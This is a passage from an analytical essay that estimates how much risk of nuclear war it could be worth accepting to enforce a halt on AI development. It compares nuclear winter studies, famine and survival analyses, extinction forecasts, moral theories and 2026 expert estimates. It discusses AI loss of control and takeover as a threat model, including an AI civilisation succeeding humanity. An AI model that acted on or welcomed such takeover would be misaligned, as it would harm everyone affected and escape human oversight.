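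A third team, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, simulated individual fires and then the climate, and found that the amount of cooling depends on what burns (Wagman et al., 2020, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*). If dense city centres burned, the world would cool by 1 to 1.5°C, as ZME Science reported. If only suburbs burned, there would be little or no effect. But the team assumed 5 million tonnes of soot and did not model its removal by rain inside the smoke, so the study is better evidence about how high soot would rise than about how much there would be.

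Each side has accused the other of bias. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing down the cooling, because a first strike makes little sense if the country that launches it would starve from the effects. Others suspect the nuclear winter researchers of bias because many of them have campaigned for arms control. The Livermore study fits neither suspicion well, because a weapons laboratory found substantial cooling in one case and almost none in the other. A better reason for caution about the Los Alamos result is that outsiders cannot easily get the data and code to check it. The university results also call for caution because, as Jehn points out, many of them rely on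 the same few simulations.

The Los Alamos paper covers only a regional war, but its result can be roughly scaled up to a full one. In the university studies, the largest war produces 30 times as much soot as the smallest. Multiplying the Los Alamos figure by 30 gives about 6 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, close to the smallest amount in the table. At that level, hundreds of millions of people might still starve if trade stopped, but the cold would not cause five billion to starve. This estimate could easily be too low, since bigger warheads could start fiercer fires.

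The National Academies committee did not choose between the two sides and ran no models of its own. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well, and that the largest uncertainties are about what would happen before and after the climate changed. Nobody has good data on how much flammable material modern cities contain, how rubble burns, how much soot the fires would make or how much of it rain would remove. How societies would respond is just as uncertain. Because the dispute is mainly about fire, more climate simulations, such as those in the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* (2026), can do little to settle it.

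For someone who counts only the people now alive, the risk of war worth accepting to prevent extinction by AI depends heavily on this dispute. If a full war killed four fifths of humanity, extinction would be only 1.25 times as bad, which is the loss ratio R. If there were no nuclear winter and only the 360 million direct victims died, about one person in twenty, R would be nearly 19. The true figure without a nuclear winter would be lower, because the loss of trade, medicine and fuel would kill many others. Still, how cities burn could change the acceptable risk of war by a factor of ten or so.

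### Whether people could be fed

Xia and colleagues left out most of the ways people would try to save themselves, such as planting hardier crops, building more greenhouses and producing foods that need little sunlight. Jehn, who wrote with advice from ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, says farmers could cultivate seaweed and move crops to places where they would still grow, and factories could grow edible microbes in tanks. He cites a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues, who modelled rapid, large-scale adaptation with trade continuing and concluded that it could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths.

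The obstacles to feeding humanity after a nuclear war are mainly political. Jehn finds nothing in physics or present technology that would stop humanity from growing enough food, but also finds almost no research on how countries would keep trading and cooperating. When rice prices rose in 2007 and 2008, exporting countries banned sales abroad to protect their own people, although that shortage was tiny compared with what a nuclear war would cause. Preparing to make food without much sunlight could increase the supply and also help keep trade open, because a government that knew it could make such food might be less tempted to ban exports.

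The world's food stocks would last about nine months, which leaves little time to start producing new foods in large amounts. The war would also destroy much of the industry needed to make them. A shortage of fertiliser and pesticides could reduce harvests by up to 70 per cent, and some of that loss would add to the losses from cold. Deeper frost would probably cut off drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Researchers have not yet tested how well crops grow in the dim light that would follow a nuclear war, though trials are under way.

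Rivers and colleagues show that mass starvation is avoidable, and Xia and colleagues show what might happen if governments did very little to avoid it. The outcome of a full war would probably fall between these two cases, but the war would destroy or cripple the United States and Russia, both major food exporters, and many of the countries that might organise relief. Billions of deaths are therefore a real possibility if the university scientists are right about the soot. Anyone who accepts a risk of such a war is risking those deaths, mostly among people who had no part in the decision.

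### Whether anyone would survive

Even in the worst of the six wars, harvests could feed about 1.4 billion people in the second year. Humanity would die out only if something also killed almost all of those people.

In her analysis of civilisational collapse for the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez considered how far the population could fall before extinction became likely. A group of 100 to 1,000 people is large enough to avoid the worst effects of inbreeding. She therefore looked at catastrophes that would kill 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of humanity, all of which would leave far more people than that.

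The second of these is closest to a full nuclear war. It leaves 800 million survivors with ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter. Rodriguez expects a terrible period of starvation and fighting over what is left, which might reduce the population to between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions. Stored food and other supplies would then last the remaining people one to ten years while they learned to farm and fish in the new conditions. The cold would be less severe near the equator and in the Southern Hemisphere, so ordinary farming should still work in places like New Zealand and Australia, and possibly in parts of South America and central Africa. She thinks extinction is very unlikely in this case.

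Fallout does not change Rodriguez's view. In a 1983 study of a hypothetical 10,000-megaton war, about 30 per cent of the land in the Northern Hemisphere received enough radiation to kill any adult there. American and Russian weapons now total about 2,500 megatons, so she scales the figure down to 7.5 per cent. That area could still include the homes of billions of people, because most of humanity lives on a small part of the land. Damaged nuclear power stations might contaminate more, but large areas would remain safe, especially in the Southern Hemisphere.

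Rodriguez considers whether modern people would know how to live without modern supplies. European explorers, such as the members of the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, died of hunger and disease in places where local people lived well. She answers that between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves. Other survivors would have tools, lighters, fishing rods and libraries that the explorers lacked.

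She also calculates the chance that everyone would die out if 8 million people were left in 800 groups of 10,000. If each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the probability that all of them would is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, with the same 99 per cent chance for each group, the probability would rise to 45 per cent, but it is hard to see why groups that large would be so likely to die out.

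The calculation assumes, as Rodriguez acknowledges, that each group's fate is independent of the others'. Local droughts and contaminated wells fit this assumption, but a nuclear winter would affect every group at the same time. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the winter was bad enough to kill everyone, the probability of extinction would be at least 5 per cent however many groups there were. The calculation therefore shows that a series of separate misfortunes would not end humanity, but it does not show whether a single global one could.

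Rodriguez's better argument against a global cause is that its effects would be uneven. The models that predict the worst winters also predict that Australia could still grow wheat. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than survival only once the population falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000. Xia and colleagues expect 1.4 billion people to have food, and that number would have to fall by a factor of about 17,000 to reach even 80,000. But Rodriguez's analysis is preliminary. She spent two or three hours on whether survivors could farm in a nuclear winter, and about as long on radiation.

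### Whether civilisation would recover

Survival would not guarantee recovery, and the evidence on recovery is much weaker than the evidence on survival. Rodriguez left the risks of centuries of stagnation and permanent dictatorship for later work. But survivors would not have to reinvent agriculture, medicine or electricity, because they would have books, machines and people who knew how to use them. The climate would be close to normal again after ten years or more. If Australia and New Zealand kept working governments, much of the world's knowledge would survive in societies that could still use it.

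Those countries would have serious problems. Jehn cites studies finding that island nations depend on imported fuel for farming, and that New Zealand would run out of medicines if trade collapsed. An economy cut off from the factories that make its spare parts might decline for decades before it improved. But this is very different from a permanent return to subsistence farming, and nobody has convincingly described how a country with several million educated people would lose industry for good.

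A war could also do lasting damage without preventing recovery. The forum commenter who warned that a war could leave China dominant when powerful AI arrived agreed that a nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone directly, but thought that most of its danger to the long-term future was indirect. An all-out war might also end international cooperation, or it might both lead governments to release biological weapons and destroy the defences against them. How much such lasting damage matters depends on how much weight one gives to later generations.

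### Estimates of the chance of extinction

The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120 at 0.1 per cent. This includes both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so his figure for extinction alone must be lower.

The largest set of estimates comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The institute asked 169 people how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and how likely they were to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, which the organisers counted as extinction. Some participants were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, and others were experts on nuclear weapons or other dangers. Members of the public answered in a separate survey. The table gives the median answers for the period up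 to 2100. The last column divides the second probability by the first, to show roughly how likely extinction would be if nuclear weapons killed more than a tenth of humanity.

| Group | Over a tenth of humanity killed | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Experts on extinction risks in general | 7.2% | 0.7% | 10% |
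| Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% | 2% |
| Public | 10% | 2% | 20% |

The last column is the relevant one for e, the probability that a nuclear war causes extinction. The probabilities of extinction by 2100 look tiny because each is the product of two small probabilities, that of a nuclear catastrophe and that of the catastrophe leaving almost nobody alive. The forecasters' answers, excluding the public's, imply that the second probability is between one in fifty and one in ten.

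These ratios are rough, because dividing one median by another does not give the median of individuals' ratios, and there were only 13 nuclear experts. People are also bad at judging very small probabilities, and may write 0.5 per cent for something they consider almost impossible. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between the institute's forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so that accuracy is little help in deciding whom to believe about extinction. Much of the disagreement between the forecasters was about nuclear winter.

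Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that all these estimates are far too high. It puts the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, a number reached by combining two figures. The first is based on the death tolls of past wars. The second is the product of three probabilities: a 1.3 per cent yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.2 per cent chance that this causes a global food shortage, and a one in a million chance that the shortage leads to extinction.

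The result depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-million figure. The author chose it because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so it has roughly that chance of dying out in any one year. A commenter objected that this is the risk in ordinary times, and that a starving species might face a quite different one. The author replied that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that a famine would only raise their risk to that of a typical mammal. This is a reason to expect a low risk, but not specifically one in a million.

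A second critic questioned whether anyone could be so confident about something as poorly understood as a nuclear war. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is practically zero and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100,000, the average is 1 in a million, even though the lower figure is probably right. Before 2008, banks used models that wrongly showed a collapse in mortgage securities to be almost impossible. The author answered that uncertainty can make an estimate too high as well as too low, and that the superforecasters could be right only if causes missing from the calculation accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the risk.

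The critic has the stronger argument here. When a calculation gives a risk of a few in a trillion, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. The author also combined the two figures with a geometric mean, which gives the smaller one great influence. An ordinary average, which expected value requires, would be almost fifty times as high. But the post's case against the nuclear experts' 7 per cent is good. Nobody has described in detail how a war with present arsenals would kill the last people in the Southern Hemisphere.

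### A defensible range

If major powers fired a thousand or more warheads, many of them at cities, a defensible range for the chance of human extinction would be about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. This range covers extinction that the war causes within about a generation, including through cold, hunger, disease and any other weapons that governments release. It excludes disasters that might come much later. A regional war would be far less dangerous.

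The range rests on two judgements. The first is that the known effects of a war would leave many millions of people alive, even if the university scientists are right about the soot. The crop models and the milder conditions in the south support this, and far fewer people would be needed to continue the species. The second is about what the models may have missed. Most simulations stop after 15 or 20 years, and the National Academies committee mentions that ice and snow could reflect enough sunlight to cause a long-lasting ice age. Few people have studied what would happen to ecosystems, and even fewer have studied the combined effects of famine, ultraviolet light, disease and biological weapons.

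The lower figure assumes a 1 per cent chance that researchers have overlooked something important and, if so, a 1 per cent chance that it would kill everyone. The upper figure raises those chances to 10 per cent and 20 per cent, and is close to what the superforecasters' answers imply. Someone who trusts the nuclear experts' answers more than the arguments about food and geography could go as high as 7 per cent. An estimate much below 1 in 10,000 would require more confidence in untested models than the people who built them have.

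The loss ratio cannot exceed 1/e, so its upper limit for a full nuclear war is between 50 and 10,000. If e is as low as 1 in 10,000, the ratio depends almost entirely on how bad a war with survivors would be.

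## How much worse extinction is than a war with survivors

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between that war and extinction, but he believed the second difference was "very much greater".

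If the two differences in Parfit's comparison were equal, extinction would be twice as bad as the war, and the loss ratio, R, would be 2. The majority view implies an R below 2. Parfit's own view implies an R far above 2, though he gave no figure.

His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history lasted one day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. After a war that killed 99 per cent of people, the survivors' descendants could still live through the rest of that history.

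Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret all the happy lives that extinction prevents. Others, who care mainly about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret extinction because the greatest achievements in these areas would probably come in future centuries.

Both groups have to assume that the survivors recover. A 99 per cent war would leave about 80 million people, and Parfit did not discuss whether they would rebuild or what kind of world they would build. So R depends on whether future generations count and how much of their future the war would spoil. To compare moral views on equal terms, we can assume a full-scale war that kills 65 per cent of people now alive and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

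### Counting only the living

For someone who counts only people now alive, R is about 1.5, because extinction would also kill the third of humanity that would survive the war. If hunger, cold and grief halved the value of the survivors' remaining lives, R would fall to about 1.2.

Person-affecting views give this way of counting a philosophical basis. People who die lose the rest of their lives, but if someone is never born, nobody exists who has lost anything. These views also avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which many find intolerable. If every extra life worth living makes the world better, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit accepted that classical utilitarianism leads to this conclusion and admitted that he had not found a theory that solved this and the related problems.

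On a strict person-affecting view, most of the lasting damage from a war also doesn't count. War changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations the people alive would be different from those who would have lived in peace. As long as their lives are worth living, the war was not worse for them, because without it they would never have existed. Parfit raised this problem about energy policies that risk a catastrophe in the distant future. He found it disturbing that such policies plainly have bad effects, yet choosing them is worse for no one. On the strict view, R therefore stays near 1.5 even if the war leaves every later generation in poverty.

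In milder versions, future people count, but less than people already alive. The discount has to be very steep to make much difference. Suppose humanity would last another million years, with 100 million births a year. That would be 10¹⁴ people, about 12,000 times as many as are alive today. If each counted a thousandth as much as a living person, together they would still count about 12 times as much as everyone now alive. If the war also destroyed a twentieth of the future's value, R would be about 10.

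Others hold that the absence of future people is no loss. Behind this view is what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) discusses this intuition and an objection by the philosopher John Broome, who called neutrality "greedy".

Someone who thinks that adding happy people to the world is neutral may be unable to say whether a halt was worth a nuclear war that killed billions, if thousands of later generations exist because of the halt. The deaths are bad and the extra generations are neutral, so the two together would be bad if "neutral" meant "exactly as good". It cannot mean that, because a world with one more very happy person is better than the same world with one more moderately happy person, so the two cannot both be exactly as good as a world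 with neither. "Neutral" must mean that neither world is better and the two are not equally good. Under this looser meaning, the war and the extra generations together can also be neither better nor worse.

A pessimist could go further and welcome extinction because it would prevent all future suffering. Parfit rejected a similar argument. He held that if future people's lives are worth living despite some suffering, it would be better for them to suffer less but not for them never to exist. For anyone he does not persuade, R could be below 1, which would remove the case for risking a war to prevent extinction.

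### The long future

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, including on people not yet born, matter greatly to what we should do now. Its supporters start from the fact that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon, as Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Extinction seems to differ in that it leaves no survivors. Mogensen lists Parfit, Bostrom and Ord among the philosophers who think this difference matters because of the number of good lives that would otherwise follow.

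If a billion people were alive at any one time, and each lived for a century, Parfit's billion years would contain 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million for each person now alive. The total would be higher if people settled other planets.

A nuclear war puts part of the same future at risk, so figures like these do not imply that R is in the millions. If the future is ten times as large, extinction is ten times as bad, but so is any permanent damage the war does to the future, and the size of the future cancels out of the ratio. The large numbers do make the war's immediate deaths negligible by comparison, so R depends almost entirely on the chance that the war causes extinction or permanently damages humanity's future.

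*Nuclear weapons*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20 to 50 per cent. It reports estimates of 0.005 to 1 per cent for the existential risk (which includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction) from nuclear war. Dividing this risk by the chance of war gives a probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20 that a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe, so R would be between 20 and 10,000. Using Ord's estimate of 0.1 per cent for the existential risk narrows R to between 200 and 500. But a "nuclear war" in these forecasts could be a small one, and R for a full-scale war would be lower.

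The future may also be much shorter than a billion years, because humanity faces other dangers. If those dangers carried a 10 per cent chance of extinction every century, humanity could expect to last only about another thousand years. At 100 million births a year, 12 times as many people would still be born in that time as are alive now. If the war destroyed a twentieth of that future's value, R would be about 10, compared with 17 for a very long future. Longtermism therefore gives a very different answer from counting only people alive now, even if humanity can expect to last only another thousand years.

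During the Cold War, concern for future generations usually counted against taking nuclear risks. People debated whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning whether Soviet rule would be worse than a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that the question was too narrow, because it left out people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, the effects of a war on future generations. Yudkowsky appeals to the same concern for future generations to argue for accepting a risk of war. This is consistent with McMahan's objection, because humanity would still have had a future under Soviet rule but would have none after extinction by AI.

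### Humanity as something to preserve

Someone can think extinction uniquely bad without adding up future lives. Frick argues that humanity may have final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to such value is to sustain what has it. People who want to save a species of whale or an ancient language often think this way. They want it to continue, but they don't necessarily want as many whales or speakers as possible. This view gives a reason to prevent extinction without leading to the Repugnant Conclusion.

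The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already care about. He asks us to imagine that everyone now alive will live out a normal life, but no more children will be born. He thinks most of us would be appalled, and that much of what we do would seem pointless. Someone looking for a cure for cancer or adding to a musical tradition relies on later generations to benefit from the work or carry it on.

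Scheffler's argument applies better to sudden extinction by AI if it is about what we value, and not only about how knowing of our extinction would ruin our lives. The second reading would hardly apply to an AI that killed everyone in a day, because nobody would have time to despair. But we can value something beyond our own experience of it. For example, a parent may want their child to actually outlive them, not just to die believing that the child will.

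Neither philosopher says how many individual lives the survival of humanity is worth, so any value of R here is a guess. If the end of humanity is a further loss as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, extinction is twice as bad as those deaths alone and R is about 3. If that further loss is ten times as bad as the deaths, R is about 15. R does not grow with the number of future people, because on this view humanity's value does not depend on that number.

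The word "humanity" is unclear. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on extinction, notes that most people do not use the word to mean simply all living humans. Humanity seems closer to a corporate body that exists independently of its members. The paper adds that Frick leaves open what humanity's survival would consist in. A country that lost most of its citizens and all of its laws might be the same country or a new one, and it is similarly unclear whether humanity would have survived if only a few thousand people remained, with no memory of the old world.

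### A permanently worse world

For a longtermist, the most important unknown about a nuclear war is whether it would leave the world permanently worse. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that a global catastrophe could stall or reverse social progress. Open societies might lose much of their power relative to authoritarian ones, especially if they suffered the worst of the damage. According to the post, the change could become permanent if a global dictatorship took hold and never fell, or if people with worse values built powerful AI and passed those values on to it.

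The same post gives a more hopeful view of values than Beckstead does. Its author accepts that moral progress has been real, but notes that the Romans probably thought just as highly of themselves. Ruthless people might do best by looting immediately after a war, but the author expects the values of a recovered civilisation to be about as good as today's. If a few dozen independent states survived, at least one would probably develop some democratic institutions.

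That is a fair reason to expect democracy to exist somewhere after a war, but a weaker reason to expect it to prevail, because a single dictatorship with much better AI than everyone else might be able to conquer or dominate the rest. We can learn little about this risk from past collapses, since none happened in a world that could build such AI.

Small changes in this judgement have large effects on R. If a full-scale war had a 10 per cent chance of permanently halving the value of the future, the expected loss from lasting damage would be 5 per cent of that value, and R would be about 17. If the chance were 1 per cent, R would be about 67.

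Some researchers have thought the damage could be much greater. A commenter on *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, another forum post, recalled that an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile used a 30 per cent reduction in humanity's long-term potential. If that were the expected loss from a full-scale war, R would be only about 3. A longtermist with this view would accept little more risk of war than someone who counts only people alive today.

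### If AI successors have value

The future could still have value after an AI killed everyone, although longtermists usually assume that extinction would destroy all of it. The AI might go on to build a civilisation of its own, and if its members were conscious and lived well, a utilitarian would have to count their happiness like anyone else's. The longtermists' assumption does hold for an asteroid that wiped out all complex life.

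Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this weakens the case for slowing AI down. He considers three moral perspectives: total utilitarianism, valuing the survival of the human species, and concern for people now alive. He thinks a long delay to make AI safer is clearly beneficial only from the second, which he does not find compelling. People now alive might lose more from waiting for better medicine than they would gain in safety, and a utilitarian has no reason to prefer human happiness to the happiness of machines.

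A critic replied in the comments on the post that most of the value in the future would come from people deliberately trying to create it, and very little as a by-product of economic activity. If so, an AI civilisation pursuing other goals could be enormous and still contain hardly anything of value. It might not even be conscious. A utilitarian therefore cannot assume that such a civilisation would contain much happiness.

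Most people aren't trying to maximise happiness either, as Barnett could answer, but people do want good lives for themselves and those they love, and they have some sympathy for strangers. There is no comparable reason to expect this of an AI whose makers lost control of it. The best estimate of the value of such an AI's civilisation is therefore well below that of a human one, though not zero.

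Let a be the value of the AI's civilisation as a fraction of the value of the human future it replaces. For a longtermist, the loss from extinction by AI is multiplied by 1 − a, while the loss from a nuclear war stays the same, so R is also multiplied by 1 − a. If R would otherwise be 17, it falls to about 15 when a is 0.1, to about 8 when a is 0.5 and to less than 2 when a is 0.9. If a is above about 0.94, the war would be worse than extinction by AI. But a would be negative if the AI's civilisation contained more suffering than happiness, and R would then be higher than 17.

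Someone who thinks AI successors are equally likely to be as valuable as humans or worth nothing should set *a* at 0.5. That halves the acceptable risk of war but does not remove the case for a halt. One can overturn the longtermist argument in this way only if one is nearly sure that the AI's future would be about as good as ours.

This affects only people who value the future impartially. An AI successor would do nothing for the people it had killed, and it would not preserve humanity in Frick's sense unless machines could be members of humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) nonetheless reports that proposals to let AI succeed humanity are gaining momentum. Some supporters explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying humans, while others hold more extreme positions.

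### What a halt costs people now alive

An enforced halt would postpone whatever good superintelligence could do. The harm from that delay is part of c, the net harm of a halt as a fraction of the harm of extinction. The harm from delay may be large for people who count only the living. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the patient could die before one arrives.

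Bostrom derives a formula for how long the people now alive should wait before building superintelligence. He assumes that without it they die at a steady 2.5 per cent a year. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk of extinction each year, and that risk starts at 50 per cent, the formula gives a wait of about nine years. If the risk starts at 95 per cent, the wait is about fifteen years. If it starts at 10 per cent, there should be no wait, because another year of research would lower the risk by only one percentage point, while 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year.

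The formula's steady death rate overstates how many people now alive would die during a short delay, because most of them will die in old age, decades from now. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of humanity, which is less than a third of the rate in his formula. With a rate of 0.75 per cent, the formula gives a wait of nearly five years when the risk starts at 10 per cent, and about twenty when it starts at 50 per cent. Twenty years is probably too long, because people now alive would be dying faster by then. But even on Bostrom's assumptions about medicine, people now alive have good reason to wait at levels of risk where his own figures favour going ahead.

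At the same death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year halt. If superintelligence could have given them the same very long lives as everyone else, people now alive would lose about 7 per cent as much from the halt as from extinction (c ≈ 0.07), allowing for the chance that AI would have killed them anyway. A ten-year halt that lowered the risk of extinction from 10 to 8 per cent would then do more harm than good, even with no added risk of war. If the halt lowered the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points, the break-even risk of war would be about 20 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if the halt did no other harm.

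These losses are smaller if extra centuries of life are worth less than they seem. Some people feel that after about seventy years a person has had a full life and would gain little from more years. Bostrom suspects that this feeling reflects the illness and loneliness of old age today, which better medicine might cure. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. That shows that old people want to live, but not that anyone would value their thousandth year as much as their fortieth.

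Bostrom's paper provoked some hostility. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic feared that people would quote its figures to support acceleration while ignoring the moral questions it sets aside. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered, though he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. Taken as part of such a view, his calculation is a reason to keep a halt short and use the time well.

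On a longtermist view, a delay of a few decades loses little, and the greater danger is a halt that becomes permanent. Bostrom warns that a temporary ban, if strictly enforced worldwide, might become permanent because development could not continue anywhere. The organisation that enforced it might also push the world towards totalitarian rule. If a halt had a 1 per cent chance of permanently halving the value of the future, c would be 0.005. With a risk reduction of 2 percentage points and R at 17, this would lower the break-even risk of war from 34 to 25 per cent.

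### The views compared

The table assumes a halt that lowers the probability of human extinction by AI by 2 percentage points, and the same full-scale war in every case. Except where stated, the halt has no other downsides. All the ratios are estimates. Longtermists' estimates differ by a factor of about twenty, depending on how much lasting damage they expect from the war. That is a larger factor than the one between the middle longtermist estimate and one that counts only people alive today.

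| View | Loss ratio (R) | Break-even risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 1.5 | 3% |
| The same, and survivors' lives lose half their value | 1.2 | 2% |
| The same as the first row, but a ten-year halt delays very long lives | 1.5 | None: the halt does more harm than good |
| Future people count a thousandth as much as the living, and humanity lasts a million years | 10 | 19% |
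| The end of humanity is as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, and adds to them | 3 | 6% |
| The end of humanity is ten times as bad as those deaths, and adds to them | 15 | 29% |
| Longtermism, with 30% of the future's value lost in the war | 3 | 7% |
| Longtermism, with 5% lost | 17 | 34% |
| Longtermism, with 0.5% lost | 67 | 100% |
| Longtermism, with 5% lost and AI successors half as valuable as humans | 8 | 17% |
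| Longtermism, with 5% lost and AI successors 90% as valuable | 1.7 | 3% |

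## How far high estimates of AI extinction can be trusted

The last table was based on the assumption that a halt would lower the probability of AI extinction by 2 percentage points. A halt can do that only if the probability is already at least 2 per cent, and experts disagree about whether it is. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent.

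### How people arrive at the numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares became nearly certain of extinction by argument, without past cases or a statistical model to draw on. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared making an AI to growing an organism. He said developers end up with AIs that do things nobody asked for, and have very little ability to make them care about good things. He thinks this is tolerable only while the AIs are weak.

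Their conclusion applies only if someone builds superintelligence with something like current techniques. The overall probability of extinction by AI is therefore lower than the probability of extinction if someone builds it. Suppose extinction is 95 per cent likely if someone builds superintelligence this way, and there is a 60 per cent chance that someone does. The overall probability is then 57 per cent, plus any risk from AI built with other techniques.

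The figures quoted most often come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey ran in autumn 2023, and its results appeared in a journal in 2025. Almost all the researchers answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. Most also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

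| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming people build AI that outperforms them at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

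Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it cannot be more probable than AI extinction in general. Yet the median estimate among researchers asked about loss of control was twice the median among those asked the general question. Each researcher saw only one of the three questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made extinction easier to imagine. The means are about two or three times the medians because a minority gave very high estimates.

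Only 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and their level of worry about AI may not have been typical. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are experts on AI but have no special skill at forecasting. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events.

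The choice of people matters as much as the wording. Visitors to a public event at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to almost the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the audience, who had chosen to attend, and partly to the added word "unimpeded" in the question. In November 2026 researchers put the original question to 241 language models, which gave answers of around 10 per cent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). These answers are hardly independent evidence, because the models learned from text in which people discuss these estimates.

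Forecasters tend to give lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. (EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion* gives the figures as 6 and 1 per cent, but those are the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause.) The participants debated for four months and could earn money by persuading their opponents, but the two groups did not converge.

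Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, which AI researchers lack, but they earned it mostly on geopolitical questions, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains. The tournament also took place before most people had used a chatbot.

Newer forecasts are still fairly low. In March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. In their forecasts, the chance that AI kills about a billion people is less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050, and extinction would have to be less likely than that.

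### What researchers said in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

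Others gave higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites one from an interview with Geoffrey Irving and another from a news report about Marcus Williams. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a November post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The table also includes a 2025 figure from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026).

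| Person | Probability | Of what | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
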